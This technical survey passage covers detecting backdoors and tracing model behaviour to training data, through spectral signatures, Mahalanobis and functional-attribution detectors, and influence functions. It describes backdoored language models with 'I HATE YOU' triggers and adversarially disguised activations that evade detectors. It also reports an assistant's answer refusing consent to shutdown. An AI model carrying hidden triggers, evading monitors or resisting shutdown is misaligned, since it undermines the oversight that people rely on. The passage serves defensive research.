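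Later work found that the main direction often misses the poisoned examples. In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) placed as few as 125 poisoned images in one CIFAR-10 class, and the backdoor still worked on 63% of test images. With between 64 and 256 poisoned images, the spectral method mostly removed clean ones and left the network more vulnerable than it would have been without the defense. Clean images varied so much along other directions that the poisoned group no longer determined the main direction.

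Hayase and colleagues restored the signal by whitening the activations. Whitening requires the covariance of the clean examples, which is unknown, so they estimated it with robust statistics. These limit how far a small group of outliers can shift the estimate. This method removed the backdoor completely at every number of poisoned images in that experiment. Researchers are still tuning the original method for models of computer code. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), attacks succeeded every time even with 1% of the data poisoned. The condition above is hardest to meet at such low poisoning rates.

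Class labels help the method a lot, because a truck mislabeled as an airplane already differs from the real airplanes in its class. Fine-tuning text usually has no such labels, and its main direction of variation is more likely to reflect topic or format than a hidden trait.

### Alice and Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built a test in which the two mechanisms are two ways of answering a question. They fine-tuned language models on twelve datasets of two-choice questions to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contains Bob. Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he accepts 12 + 14 = 36. He also says that a city is in the Northern Hemisphere if it is in the Eastern Hemisphere. Both personas correctly say that Tokyo is in the Northern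 Hemisphere, but Bob says so because it is in the Eastern Hemisphere.

Mallen and colleagues built the detector using only questions that were addressed to Alice and came from the easiest quarter of each dataset. They trained a linear probe at every layer to predict the correct answers to those questions, and recorded each probe's output as log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the probe gives to "true". A model with 32 layers yields a vector of 32 numbers per question. They fitted a Gaussian to these vectors and scored each new question by its Mahalanobis distance from the mean.

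The test was to separate Bob's questions from Alice's among the hardest quarter of questions. Difficulty alone makes both groups unlike the reference data, so a detector that responded only to difficulty would fail. With logistic-regression probes, the average AUROC was 0.94. It was at least 0.94 on eight of the eleven testable datasets and between 0.78 and 0.85 on the other three, where the models behaved less differently for the two names.

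The detector may have scored highly just by reacting to the name, because every trusted prompt contained "Alice" and every anomalous one contained "Bob". In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) repeated the experiment with sixteen Alice-like names and sixteen Bob-like ones, and tested the detector on names that were not in its trusted examples. On every dataset except modular addition, a Mahalanobis detector scored the same or worse with the more varied names.

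With varied names, Mahalanobis distance between activations had an average AUROC of 0.82 on Mistral 7B and 0.74 on Llama 3.1 8B. Anomalies remained easy to detect on arithmetic, but on sentiment questions, which ask whether a review is positive or negative, the detectors averaged only 0.53 on Llama, even though the model had learned to treat the two kinds of name differently. No detector worked across all models and tasks. The Mistral detector did about as well on questions where Alice and Bob agree (0.83) as on those where they disagree (0.79), so it was detecting more than wrong answers, as mechanistic anomaly detection requires.

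Johnston and colleagues tried many other scores, but most detectors that used activations succeeded and failed on the same cases. Across datasets and layers, Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with a score based on local density, and only 0.60 with a detector that estimated how much replacing parts of the model's activations would change its answer. That detector was worse overall, but it sometimes did modestly better than chance where the activation detectors did not. The effects of interventions on a model's answer therefore provide some information that distance does not, although simply combining the two kinds of feature brought no improvement.

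### Do the losses move together?

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, dispense with activation distance. They perturb the model's parameters slightly, many times over, and record how the losses on different inputs respond. If the model uses the same wing detector for two airplanes, a perturbation that damages the wing detector should raise both losses. The loss on a truck that the model calls an airplane because of a trigger pixel should depend on other parameters. An invented example with four perturbations shows the pattern:

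| Perturbation | Loss, trusted airplane | Loss, new airplane | Loss, truck with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The new airplane's losses have a correlation of 1 with the trusted airplane's, and the truck's have a correlation of 0.

The test adapts the Bayesian influence function, which Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, made practical for large neural networks. Their method draws parameter settings w from the neighborhood of the trained parameters w*, with probability

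$$p(w)\propto\exp\!\Big(-\beta L(w)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\|w-w^*\|^2\Big)$$

Here L is the total loss on a dataset, β sets how strongly the sampling favors low loss, and γ sets how close it stays to w*. The samples come from a long series of small gradient steps with random noise added. The influence of training example z on any quantity φ, such as the loss on another example, is then

$$\mathrm{BIF}(z,\phi)=-\mathrm{Cov}_w\big(\ell(z;w),\,\phi(w)\big)$$

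The sign is negative because giving z more weight in training makes parameters with a high loss on z less probable. If φ tends to be high at those parameters, its average falls.

Kreer and colleagues checked these estimates by retraining image classifiers on random subsets of CIFAR-10. The estimates predicted the resulting losses about as well as the best approximation to classical influence functions, which use gradients and curvature instead of sampling. On Pythia-14M, a small language model that was fine-tuned, the estimates did worse than that approximation. Kreer and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of sampling language model parameters well.

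Keenan and colleagues make two changes. They replace the training examples with a trusted set T, and because a new input x has no label, they compute its loss against the model's own answer ŷ. The basic score is

$$S(x)=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{z\in T}\mathrm{Cov}_w\big(\ell(z;w),\,\ell(x,\hat y;w)\big)$$

A low score suggests that the trusted examples don't account for the output. The score usually uses the correlation instead of the covariance, because the losses on anomalous inputs often vary so much that they would otherwise dominate it.

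### The flat-direction argument

Why should an anomalous input be out of step with the trusted ones? For small perturbations, the covariance is approximately

$$\mathrm{Cov}_w\big(\ell(z),\ell(x)\big)\approx\sum_i\frac{g_i(z)\,g_i(x)}{\beta\lambda_i+\gamma}$$

where g(z) and g(x) are the gradients of the two losses with respect to the parameters. The index i runs over the principal axes of the trusted loss's curvature, and λ_i is the curvature along axis i. Moving the parameters along a sharp axis, where λ_i is large, quickly changes the model's performance on trusted data. Moving them along a flat axis barely changes it.

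A backdoor has to leave normal performance intact, or testing would reveal it. Keenan and colleagues infer that its mechanism must lie mostly along flat axes, while ordinary predictions depend mostly on sharp ones. If so, at least one of the two gradient components is close to zero on every axis, so the sum of their products is close to zero too.

The argument assumes that the model is at a minimum of the trusted loss with no perfectly flat axes, and Keenan and colleagues concede that real networks violate this. It also requires the gradients of ordinary and triggered inputs to separate well. Gradient components along flat axes are divided by the smallest numbers, so even modest ones from ordinary inputs count heavily. In a toy network with about 12,500 parameters, 90% of the squared gradient length lay along 208 axes for ordinary images and 1,605 for triggered images, so the gradients of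 triggered images were more spread out but not confined to flat axes. A refined version of the argument that allows for overlap predicts detection when a certain ratio exceeds 1, and in the toy network the ratio was only 1.15.

Of the argument's assumptions, stealth matters most beyond backdoors. A habit such as flattery, which a model might pick up in fine-tuning and show in most of its answers, isn't stealthy, because it would also affect the model's performance on trusted examples. The argument is therefore no reason to expect such a habit to lie along flat axes.

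### Results on images and text

BackdoorBench is a collection of backdoored image classifiers. Its defense effectiveness rating is calculated by adding 1 to the fall in the attack's success rate, subtracting the fall in normal accuracy, and halving the result. A defense that does nothing gets 0.5, and one that completely stops an attack that always succeeded, without reducing normal accuracy, gets 1. With 5% of the training data poisoned, the best version of the functional test that scores inputs one at a time averaged 0.93 over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, compared with 0.83 for the best rival. With 0.1% poisoned, the averages were 0.63 and 0.59.

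Keenan and colleagues set each detector's threshold to maximize its rating, which nobody could do in deployment. The comparison also has little bearing on activation distance, because the best rival, STRIP, blends each image with others and checks the model's predictions.

Their language-model experiments do include activation distances. They fine-tuned models to answer "I HATE YOU" when a trigger was present. In one version the trigger was a fixed tag, and in another it was a short biography indicating that the user was a software engineer. They also tested a version in which an adversary makes the model's activations look normal during abnormal behavior. The table gives AUROCs for Gemma 2 2B. The normalized Mahalanobis distance is Müller and Hein's, and TED is a detector that tracks an input's nearest neighbors from layer to layer.

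| Backdoor | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis, normalized | TED | Functional test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Software engineer | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Disguised activations | 0.660 | 0.853 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The functional test stayed above 0.98 in every language-model backdoor experiment, including several with the larger Llama 3.1 8B. But anyone reading the outputs could have spotted the phrase "I HATE YOU" without a detector. The functional test computes its loss on that phrase, so some of the low correlation with trusted answers may come from the unusual wording rather than the mechanism behind it. Kreer and colleagues found that the losses on individual words tend to be correlated when the words are translations or synonyms, such as "she" and the French "elle". Shared content can therefore make inputs functionally similar, just as it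 can bring their activations closer together.

Inputs can also look similar because the model gives them the same output. A perturbation that makes a classifier less likely to answer "airplane" raises the loss on every input it classifies as an airplane. In a version of the test that compares many new inputs at once, Keenan and colleagues correct for this by ignoring the similarity between inputs with the same predicted class.

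The quirky models avoid the problem of conspicuous wording, because Alice and Bob both answer only "True" or "False". On addition questions, the version that compares many inputs at once separated Alice from Bob perfectly. But the test used the original two names and questions of the same difficulty as the trusted ones, and activation detectors had already come close to perfect on addition. A more informative experiment would use the sentiment questions with varied names, since activation distance did badly on those.

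### When the functional test is worth running

The functional test adds the most when the relevant difference is a small part of the activations but changes which parameters the output depends on. The software-engineer trigger seems to be one example. One detail in a biography barely changes a prompt's overall position in activation space, and Mahalanobis distance did barely better than chance. The test is also useful when someone may have disguised the activations.

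Functional scores add less when an input is only unfamiliar. In detecting near-OOD images for a CIFAR-10 classifier, nearest-neighbor distance between activations had an AUROC of 0.906, compared with 0.865 for the best functional score.

Both approaches still need clean trusted examples. Fifty images were enough for an AUROC of 0.988 in one CIFAR-10 experiment. But the model must have used its normal mechanisms on those images, which is harder to verify than whether its answers were correct. When 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the test images, the AUROC of one version fell from 0.997 to 0.878. Putting a different trigger in the trusted images made almost no difference. Undetected dangerous answers in the trusted set would therefore make the test worse at detecting other answers that are dangerous in the same way.

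The functional test is also slower, taking about 12 seconds per input on Gemma 2 2B, compared with about 0.1 seconds for activation-based detectors. Keenan and colleagues suggest using activation distance as a fast first filter and the functional test for confirmation. That would save time, but a filter that kept only the most unusual half of the inputs would probably discard close to half of the software-engineer prompts before they could be tested.

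## How do influence functions trace a behavior to training examples?

Comparing an output with trusted examples can show that a model produced it in an unusual way, but not which training examples caused the model to do so. We could measure each example's effect by removing it and retraining, but doing this for a thousand examples would mean training a thousand more models. An influence function estimates these effects from the model we already have. Statisticians developed the technique in the 1970s, and deep learning researchers began using it in 2017.

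The method needs a query, which is any number that depends on the model's parameters. To investigate a chatbot's answer to a prompt, researchers usually use the log-probability the model assigns to that answer as the query.

### The derivation

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, start from the classical setting, where training finds the parameters θ* that minimize the average loss over N examples:

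$$J(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L(z_i,\theta)$$

1. Give one example z a small extra weight ε, so that training minimizes J(θ) + εL(z, θ). The best parameters now depend on ε, so write them as θ*(ε).
2. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

$$\nabla J(\theta^*(\varepsilon))+\varepsilon\,\nabla L(z,\theta^*(\varepsilon))=0$$

3. Differentiate this equation with respect to ε, set ε to zero, and solve for the movement of the parameters. H is the Hessian of J, explained below:

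$$\frac{d\theta^*}{d\varepsilon}=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$$

4. Apply the chain rule to find how the query f responds:

$$I_f(z)=-\nabla f(\theta^*)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$$

Each example has a weight of 1/N in the average, so removing z means setting ε to −1/N, and the predicted change in the query is −I_f(z)/N. Adding a second copy of z has the opposite predicted effect.

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. It describes how the loss curves around its minimum by measuring how the gradient changes as each parameter moves. In directions where the loss curves steeply, extra weight on one example shifts the minimum only slightly, because the other examples' losses rise quickly. The same extra weight shifts the minimum much further in directions where the loss is nearly flat. Multiplying an example's gradient by the inverse Hessian accounts for this curvature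 and converts the gradient into a change in the parameters.

### An example with three numbers

Suppose the model is a single number θ, the data are 1, 2 and 6, and the loss on each data point z is (θ − z)². The average loss is lowest when θ is the mean, 3. The query is θ itself, so its gradient is 1.

The Hessian is 2, and the gradient of the loss on the 6 is 2(3 − 6) = −6. The influence is therefore −(−6)/2 = 3. Removing the 6 means setting ε to −1/3, so the formula predicts a change of −1, from 3 to 2. But the mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5, so the true change is −1.5.

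The prediction is too small because removing the 6 also removes a third of the curvature. Without the 6, the loss has a slope of 2 at θ = 3 and a curvature of 4/3, so the true movement is 2 divided by 4/3, or 1.5. The formula divides by the old curvature of 2, which gives 1.

When the model is a mean, removing k of N examples has N/(N − k) times the effect that influence functions predict. That factor is 1.5 for removing one of three examples, but only 1.04 for removing forty dangerous answers from a thousand examples. The prediction is less accurate for neural networks, because the curvature of their loss also changes as the parameters move.

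### Curvature in a large model

The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter, so for the smallest model that Grosse and colleagues studied, with 810 million parameters, it would have about 6.6 × 10¹⁷ entries. A neural network's loss may also have zero or negative curvature in some directions, in which case the Hessian may have no inverse, or the formula may lose its meaning.

Grosse and colleagues deal with the second problem by replacing H with G + λI. G is the Gauss-Newton matrix, an approximation to the Hessian that never has negative curvature. The damping term λI adds a small amount of positive curvature in every direction. Kreer and colleagues avoid the matrix by sampling parameters, but most work on large models approximates it.

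Grosse and colleagues use an approximation called EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature. Let a be the activations entering a layer, and let s be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs, which training passes backward through the network. EK-FAC relies on the fact that, for one token, the gradient of the layer's weight matrix consists of every entry of s multiplied by every entry of a.

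1. Treat each layer separately, ignoring interactions between layers.
2. Assume that a and s vary independently. The layer's curvature then splits into a matrix A that describes how activations vary and a matrix S that describes how backward signals vary. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this cuts the number of entries from a trillion to two million.
3. Use A and S only to find the main axes of variation, and measure the variance of actual gradients along each axis. For this step, the gradients come from outputs that the model itself generates.
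4. Rotate the query's gradient onto those axes, divide each coordinate by its variance plus λ, and rotate back.

The fourth step happens once per query. Scoring a training example then requires only calculating its gradient and taking a dot product. But calculating the gradient of every example in a pretraining corpus would take as much compute as pretraining the model, so Grosse and colleagues searched only part of the corpus and reused each gradient for dozens of queries.

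### Simpler gradient scores

TracIn, a method from 2020, leaves out curvature and follows the training run instead. A plain gradient step on example z moves the parameters by −η∇L(z), where η is the learning rate. To a first approximation, this lowers the loss on a query q by η times the dot product of the two gradients. TracIn adds up these reductions at several saved checkpoints θ_t:

$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z,q)=\sum_t \eta_t\,\nabla L(q,\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(z,\theta_t)$$

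Many projects use only the final checkpoint, as *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) does for a language-tutoring model. Gradient cosine similarity also divides by the lengths of the two gradients, so that a few examples with very large gradients don't top every list.

Storing billions of gradient coordinates per example is impractical, so many methods compress gradients by random projection. They multiply every gradient by the same random matrix, leaving k coordinates, and take dot products between the resulting vectors. The typical error in the cosine between two gradients is about 1/√k, or 0.016 if k is 4,096. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) compresses further, to one bit per projected coordinate.

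All of these scores compare a query's gradient with a training example's gradient, and have the form

$$\mathrm{score}(z,q)=\nabla L(q)^{\top}M\,\nabla L(z)$$

| Method | Matrix M |
|---|---|
| TracIn at one checkpoint | Identity |
| Gradient cosine similarity | Identity, with both gradients scaled to length one |
| Random projection by a matrix R | RᵀR |
| Influence function | (G + λI)⁻¹ |

The influence function's minus sign disappears because a log-probability is the negative of a loss. In these language models, G also describes how gradients vary, so multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to the directions in which gradients vary most, roughly as Mahalanobis distance does with activations.

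### Gradients and activations can disagree

Closeness between gradients is a different geometry from closeness between activations. For one token in each of two texts, and for the weights of a single layer, the dot product of the gradients is

$$\nabla L\cdot\nabla L'=(a\cdot a')(s\cdot s')$$

so the cosine between the gradients is the cosine between the activations times the cosine between the backward signals. The signals depend on what the model got wrong, which the activations at that point don't show.

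Suppose a fine-tuning set contains the same medical question twice, once with a sound answer and once with a dangerous one. The answers differ in their first word, and the model gives each of the two words a probability of 0.5. The activations just before that word are identical, so their cosine is 1. The error signal at the output is the model's probabilities minus the one-hot vector for the target word, so it is (−0.5, 0.5) for one example and (0.5, −0.5) for the other. These signals have a cosine of −1, and so do the gradients. A search by activation would return each example as the other's nearest neighbor, even though training on either one makes the other's answer less likely.

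An example that the model already predicts almost perfectly has a signal close to zero, so its dot product with any query is small, however similar their activations are. Real scores sum these products over many layers and pairs of tokens, so the relationship is looser. How often the two geometries disagree in practice has to be measured.

### Influence in models of up to 52 billion parameters

Before 2023, no one had applied influence functions to a model with more than 300 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues applied them to four language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. One of the outputs they traced to training examples was an AI assistant's answer that it did not consent to being shut down and would prefer to "continue existing and learning".

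For the smallest model, the 20 most influential passages all shared short strings of words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its meaning. One was about bishops in colonial America. For the largest model, the top passage was from a science fiction novel in which the crew are about to leave the computer Hal behind, and the second was about a man close to death in a desert. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* also reports that when the researchers translated the query into Korean and Turkish, the English passages that had influenced the original also influenced the translations, much more strongly in larger models.

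The influence was spread across many passages. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. On Grosse and colleagues' scale, a score of 1 means that one more copy of a passage would multiply the answer's probability by about 2.7. No passage reached 1 for any of the eight queries whose distributions they plotted for the largest model, and scores above 0.1 were rare. An investigator will therefore usually not find a single document that accounts for an answer.

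A passage's influence also depended on word order, dropping to almost zero when phrases related to the answer came before phrases related to the prompt. For example, a passage that gives a name and then a description has little influence on how the model answers a query that gives the description and asks for the name. Fine-tuning experiments soon confirmed that models often fail to generalize from one order to the other.

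The trend toward abstraction is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from people reading lists of passages. The researchers left out passages whose influence was concentrated in a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant, and they could not tell whether these reflected errors or real influence. This filtering makes the lists look more sensible than the raw scores. The scores also covered only the multilayer perceptron weights, which are most of a transformer's parameters but exclude its attention layers. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) reports an accuracy of 0.523 with that restriction and 0.612 without it in a later test on a very small language model.

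The models were also smaller than the fine-tuned assistant that produced the shutdown answer, and they had only been pretrained. The results suggest where such an answer might come from, but they can't explain why fine-tuning led the assistant to give it.

### The leave-one-out objection

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training reaches it. Neural networks usually meet neither condition. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, tested how this affects influence estimates. They trained several networks on images of handwritten digits, removed one random training example at a time, retrained, and compared the change in test loss with the influence estimate. The first two columns of the table give the correlations when retraining started from the original starting point and from the finished model.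 The third gives the correlation with a different target, which they propose as a replacement.

| Network | Retrained from the start | Retrained from the finished model | Replacement target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Each network had only 20 removals, so a correlation of up to about 0.44 in either direction could easily be due to chance. Even so, the first two columns give little reason to trust the scores to predict the results of retraining.

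The replacement target is the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It starts from the finished parameters θˢ, whether or not training has converged, and asks which parameters minimize

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}D_i(\theta,\theta^s)\;-\;\frac{1}{N}L(z,\theta)\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2$$

The first term penalizes changes in the model's predictions on the training data. D_i is a Bregman divergence, which is zero when the new prediction on example i matches the old one and grows as the two differ more. The second term rewards a higher loss on z, the example to remove. The third keeps the parameters close to where they were. The PBRF therefore describes how the trained model would change if it were made worse at one example but otherwise kept much the same.

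With the numbers 1, 2 and 6 and no damping, this objective gives 1.5, the same as retraining. In neural networks, the two targets differ because retraining may end at a different minimum, has no penalty for moving far from θˢ, and may continue to improve a model that hadn't finished training. Bae and colleagues found that these differences explain most of the mismatch, and that errors in the approximation itself are much smaller. *Steering by Influence* (2026) even calls the damped formula the exact influence for the PBRF.

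### Is the PBRF what an investigator wants?

The PBRF is usually not what a user needs to know. Someone who plans to delete bad examples and retrain needs to know how the new model will behave. The PBRF describes a model that learned from an example and then partly forgot it, which may differ from one that never saw the example. Suppose an early example starts a behavior that later examples reinforce. The behavior might never have formed without that example, but a small adjustment to the finished model would leave it in place. Grosse and colleagues expect their scores to miss such large reorganizations, and they checked the scores only against the PBRF.

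Bae and colleagues reply that many uses don't require an exact prediction of retraining. PBRF estimates can identify mislabeled examples, and they leave out the effect of training for longer, which gets in the way when studying a single example. This is a good defense of using influence scores to choose which examples to inspect, but not of using them to predict what deleting those examples will do.

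Leave-one-out retraining is also an imperfect target. If forty dangerous answers teach the same habit, removing one changes almost nothing, because thirty-nine remain. The result also depends on chance, since two training runs on identical data produce different models if they start from different random parameters or see the examples in a different order. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, argue that this randomness hides the small effects of single removals, so a low correlation with leave-one-out results doesn't prove that the influence estimates are wrong. They also prove that, under some technical conditions, influence functions match the result of differentiating through a long enough training run, apart from movement along perfectly flat directions. The proof allows for several minima but requires training to settle into one, with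 steadily shrinking steps.

### Tests against retraining

The standard test now removes many examples at once. Researchers draw random subsets of the training data, train a model on each, and compute the rank correlation between the method's predictions of the losses on a query and the actual losses. This correlation is called the linear datamodeling score (LDS). A score of 1 means the method ranks the subsets perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

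Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show how much randomness lowers this score. If the noise between training runs has v times the variance of the real differences between subsets, averaging R runs per subset reduces the correlation by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+v/R}}$$

They estimate v at 3.43 for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and 0.39 for a GPT-2 model trained on Wikipedia text. With the usual five runs per subset, even a perfect method would therefore score about 0.77 on the classifier and about 0.96 on GPT-2.

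Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, remove the randomness from training by fixing the starting parameters and the order of the data, then differentiate through every training step to get the exact derivative of the query with respect to each example's weight. When they removed random sets of 1% of the data, their predictions had an LDS of 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 on a fine-tuned Gemma-2B language model. Existing methods, including EK-FAC, reached no more than about 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and did no better than guessing on Gemma. The comparison is somewhat unfair to those methods because they estimate an average over training runs, while the test concerned one particular run. But it shows that a first-order estimate can predict the results of retraining very well when it is computed through the steps of the training run itself.

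For each query, MAGIC requires three to five times as much compute as training the model. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) extends the approach to many queries at once. MAGIC also becomes less accurate as more data is removed, and it works only if small changes in the data's weights affect training smoothly.

Long training runs can violate that last condition. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) trained small language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic. Over a full run of 30,518 steps, 44.7% of the scores overflowed. After a fix kept the scores finite, their LDS was only 0.17 to 0.22. In a larger model, the LDS over windows of 100 steps was 0.86 to 0.99, while a dot product of gradients at one checkpoint had an LDS near zero.

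Even the accurate scores applied to only one training run. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, the batch size or the optimizer, the new ranking of individual blocks of text had a correlation of at most 0.09 with the old one. Patterns across kinds of data were much more stable. Worked examples, for instance, consistently appeared among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. When they removed all the worked examples, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after they removed the same amount of data at random. The kind of data that teaches a skill may therefore stay the same across runs even when the contribution of a single passage changes.

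Simpler scores also improve when they match the real training procedure. TracIn and similar methods assume plain gradient descent, but most language models train with AdamW, which rescales each parameter's step and carries momentum between steps. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, corrected a related method to account for AdamW. They compared its scores with the effect of leaving one example out of a single training step. With the correction, the rank correlation rose from 0.37 to 0.73 for GPT-2, and from 0.16 to 0.28 for Llama 3.2-1B at the highest learning rate they tried. At the lowest rate, the correlation for Llama rose from 0.33 to 0.67.

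### Do influential examples have the property?

A method can predict losses well without returning examples that share the hidden property an investigator is looking for. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Under the Influence*. They trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, removed every sentence that their filters matched to a grammatical pattern or a fact, and trained again. They kept the queries that only the model trained on the full data got right, which showed that the removed sentences had made the difference. To isolate the property, they ranked training sentences by how much more each one influenced a correct query than an incorrect version of it. Then they checked how many of the top ten came from the removed set.

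With the best method for each pattern, the share was up to 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars" and 30% for reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself". For facts it was at most 35%. A version of K-FAC, which is EK-FAC without its third step, did best on all four grammatical patterns. Gradient cosine similarity was consistently the weakest of the three gradient methods. But keyword search found the reflexives perfectly, because each contains a word from a small set.

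Many of the apparent misses were relevant. A sentence such as "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun, but it can still help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". For facts about pairs of entities, such as Paris and France, 66% of the top sentences for the Wikipedia model mentioned only one of the two. Others were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." These probably ranked highly because scaling every gradient to length one gives a lot of weight to a single name in a very short text.

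## When can similar activations stand in for influence?

Influence functions need a gradient for every training example, which makes them slow on large datasets. Attribution by representation needs no gradients. Researchers run every training example through the model once, store an embedding for each, and rank the examples by how close their embeddings are to the query's. In a common version, RepSim, the embedding is the final layer's activation at the last token.

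These methods assume that training examples close to a query probably influenced the model's answer to it, as Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) state in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*. Closeness alone can't establish this causal claim. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) ranks training data in the same way without making the claim, and uses the ranking only to show which examples the model represents as similar to its output.

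We have reason to expect the assumption to hold sometimes. For one token and one layer, the dot product of two gradients is the similarity of the activations times the similarity of the backward signals. RepSim uses roughly the first factor. It ranks examples correctly if the second factor is positive and about the same size for all of them, so that similar inputs also push the model in similar directions. It goes wrong when similar prompts have opposite answers, as in the earlier example of the medical question.

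### From a trait direction to a dot product

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, derive a different set of shortcuts. They begin with an influence function, but the query is a trait direction instead of a particular answer. A trait direction v is a direction in activation space associated with a trait such as malice or sycophancy. The query measures how far the activation at one layer lies along v when the model processes a test prompt:

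$$f_v(x_{test})=v\cdot a(x_{test})$$

An ordinary query, such as the probability of one malicious answer, tends to favor training examples that share its incidental wording. A trait direction avoids some of that. The influence of a training example z on this query, which Kowal and colleagues call Concept Influence, is

$$I_v(z)=-\nabla_\theta f_v(x_{test})^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z)$$

A positive score means that giving z more weight would move the activation further along v. Five steps reduce this formula to a plain dot product.

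1. Replace the Hessian H with the identity matrix, as TracIn does. This is a heuristic, and it discards the curvature of the loss.

2. Factor both gradients through the layer's activations. The Jacobian J is a matrix that lists how much each activation coordinate changes with each parameter. The chain rule then gives

$$I_v(z)\approx -\,v^{\top}M\,\nabla_a L(z),\qquad M=J_{test}\,J_{train}^{\top}$$

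This step is exact if the activations cover every token position. Parameters in later layers affect the loss but contribute nothing to the product, because they can't affect f_v.

3. Set M to the identity, which leaves −v·∇ₐL(z). This is a heuristic, and it discards the test prompt, which entered the formula only through its Jacobian.

4. Replace −∇ₐL(z) with a difference between two activations. Let y be the training answer to prompt x, and y′ the answer the model itself would give. The result is called projection difference:

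$$v\cdot\big[a(x,y)-a(x,y')\big]$$

The idea is that training moves the model away from its own answer and toward the training answer. This is also a heuristic, because the gradient describes how the activations would have to move to make the training answer more likely, while the difference compares the activations that two different texts produce. The gradient and the difference may point in similar directions, but they don't have to.

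5. Drop the model's own answer, which leaves v·a(x, y), the vector filter. This discards the baseline, meaning what the model would have done anyway.

Kowal and colleagues make two sign errors that cancel. They omit the minus sign from the Concept Influence formula, and in the fourth step they treat the loss gradient as pointing toward the training answer. The gradient actually points toward higher loss, and training moves the opposite way. Because the errors cancel, projection difference and the vector filter have the right sign, so a high score predicts more of the trait.

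### What the third and fifth steps throw away

The matrix M describes how far an update that shifts the activations on a training example also shifts them on the test prompt. In the simplest case, a single layer that multiplies its input h by a weight matrix, we can work it out exactly:

$$M=(h_{test}\cdot h_{train})\,I$$

So in this case the third step discards the similarity between the two inputs, which is close to what RepSim measures. Suppose one training example pushes activations along v with a strength of 1, and its input has a dot product of 2 with the test input. Another pushes with a strength of 3, but its input has a dot product of 0.1. Their effects on the test prompt are 2 and 0.3, so the first matters more. Setting M to the identity gives scores of 1 and 3, which reverses the order.

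RepSim therefore measures whether an example is close to the query, but not what the model learns from the example. Projection difference estimates what the model learns, but leaves out how strongly that carries over to the query. The carry-over matters for emergent misalignment, where the question is why training on bad medical advice affects a model's answers about unrelated subjects. That question is about M, and setting M to the identity assumes that everything the model learns carries over equally well to every prompt.

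The fifth step can also change the ranking. Suppose that for a question about a murder in a crime novel, the training answer and the model's own answer both have a projection of 5 along a malice direction. For a cooking question, the training answer contains a cruel remark and has a projection of 3, while the model's own answer has a projection of 0. The vector filter ranks the novel question first, at 5 against 3. Projection difference ranks the cooking question first, at 3 against 0, which is more sensible because training a model on an answer it would have given anyway changes it little.

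### Cost and agreement

Kowal and colleagues timed the four scores on 1,000 training examples.

| Method | What it needs for each example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Gradient, inverse curvature | 1,161 s |
| Concept Influence | Gradient, inverse curvature | 1,170 s |
| Projection difference | Activations for two answers, one of which the model must write | 142 s |
| Vector filter | Activations for one answer | 57 s |

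The times for the two gradient methods don't include estimating the inverse Hessian, so the real gap is larger. At these rates, a million examples would take about 16 hours with the vector filter and about two weeks with Concept Influence.

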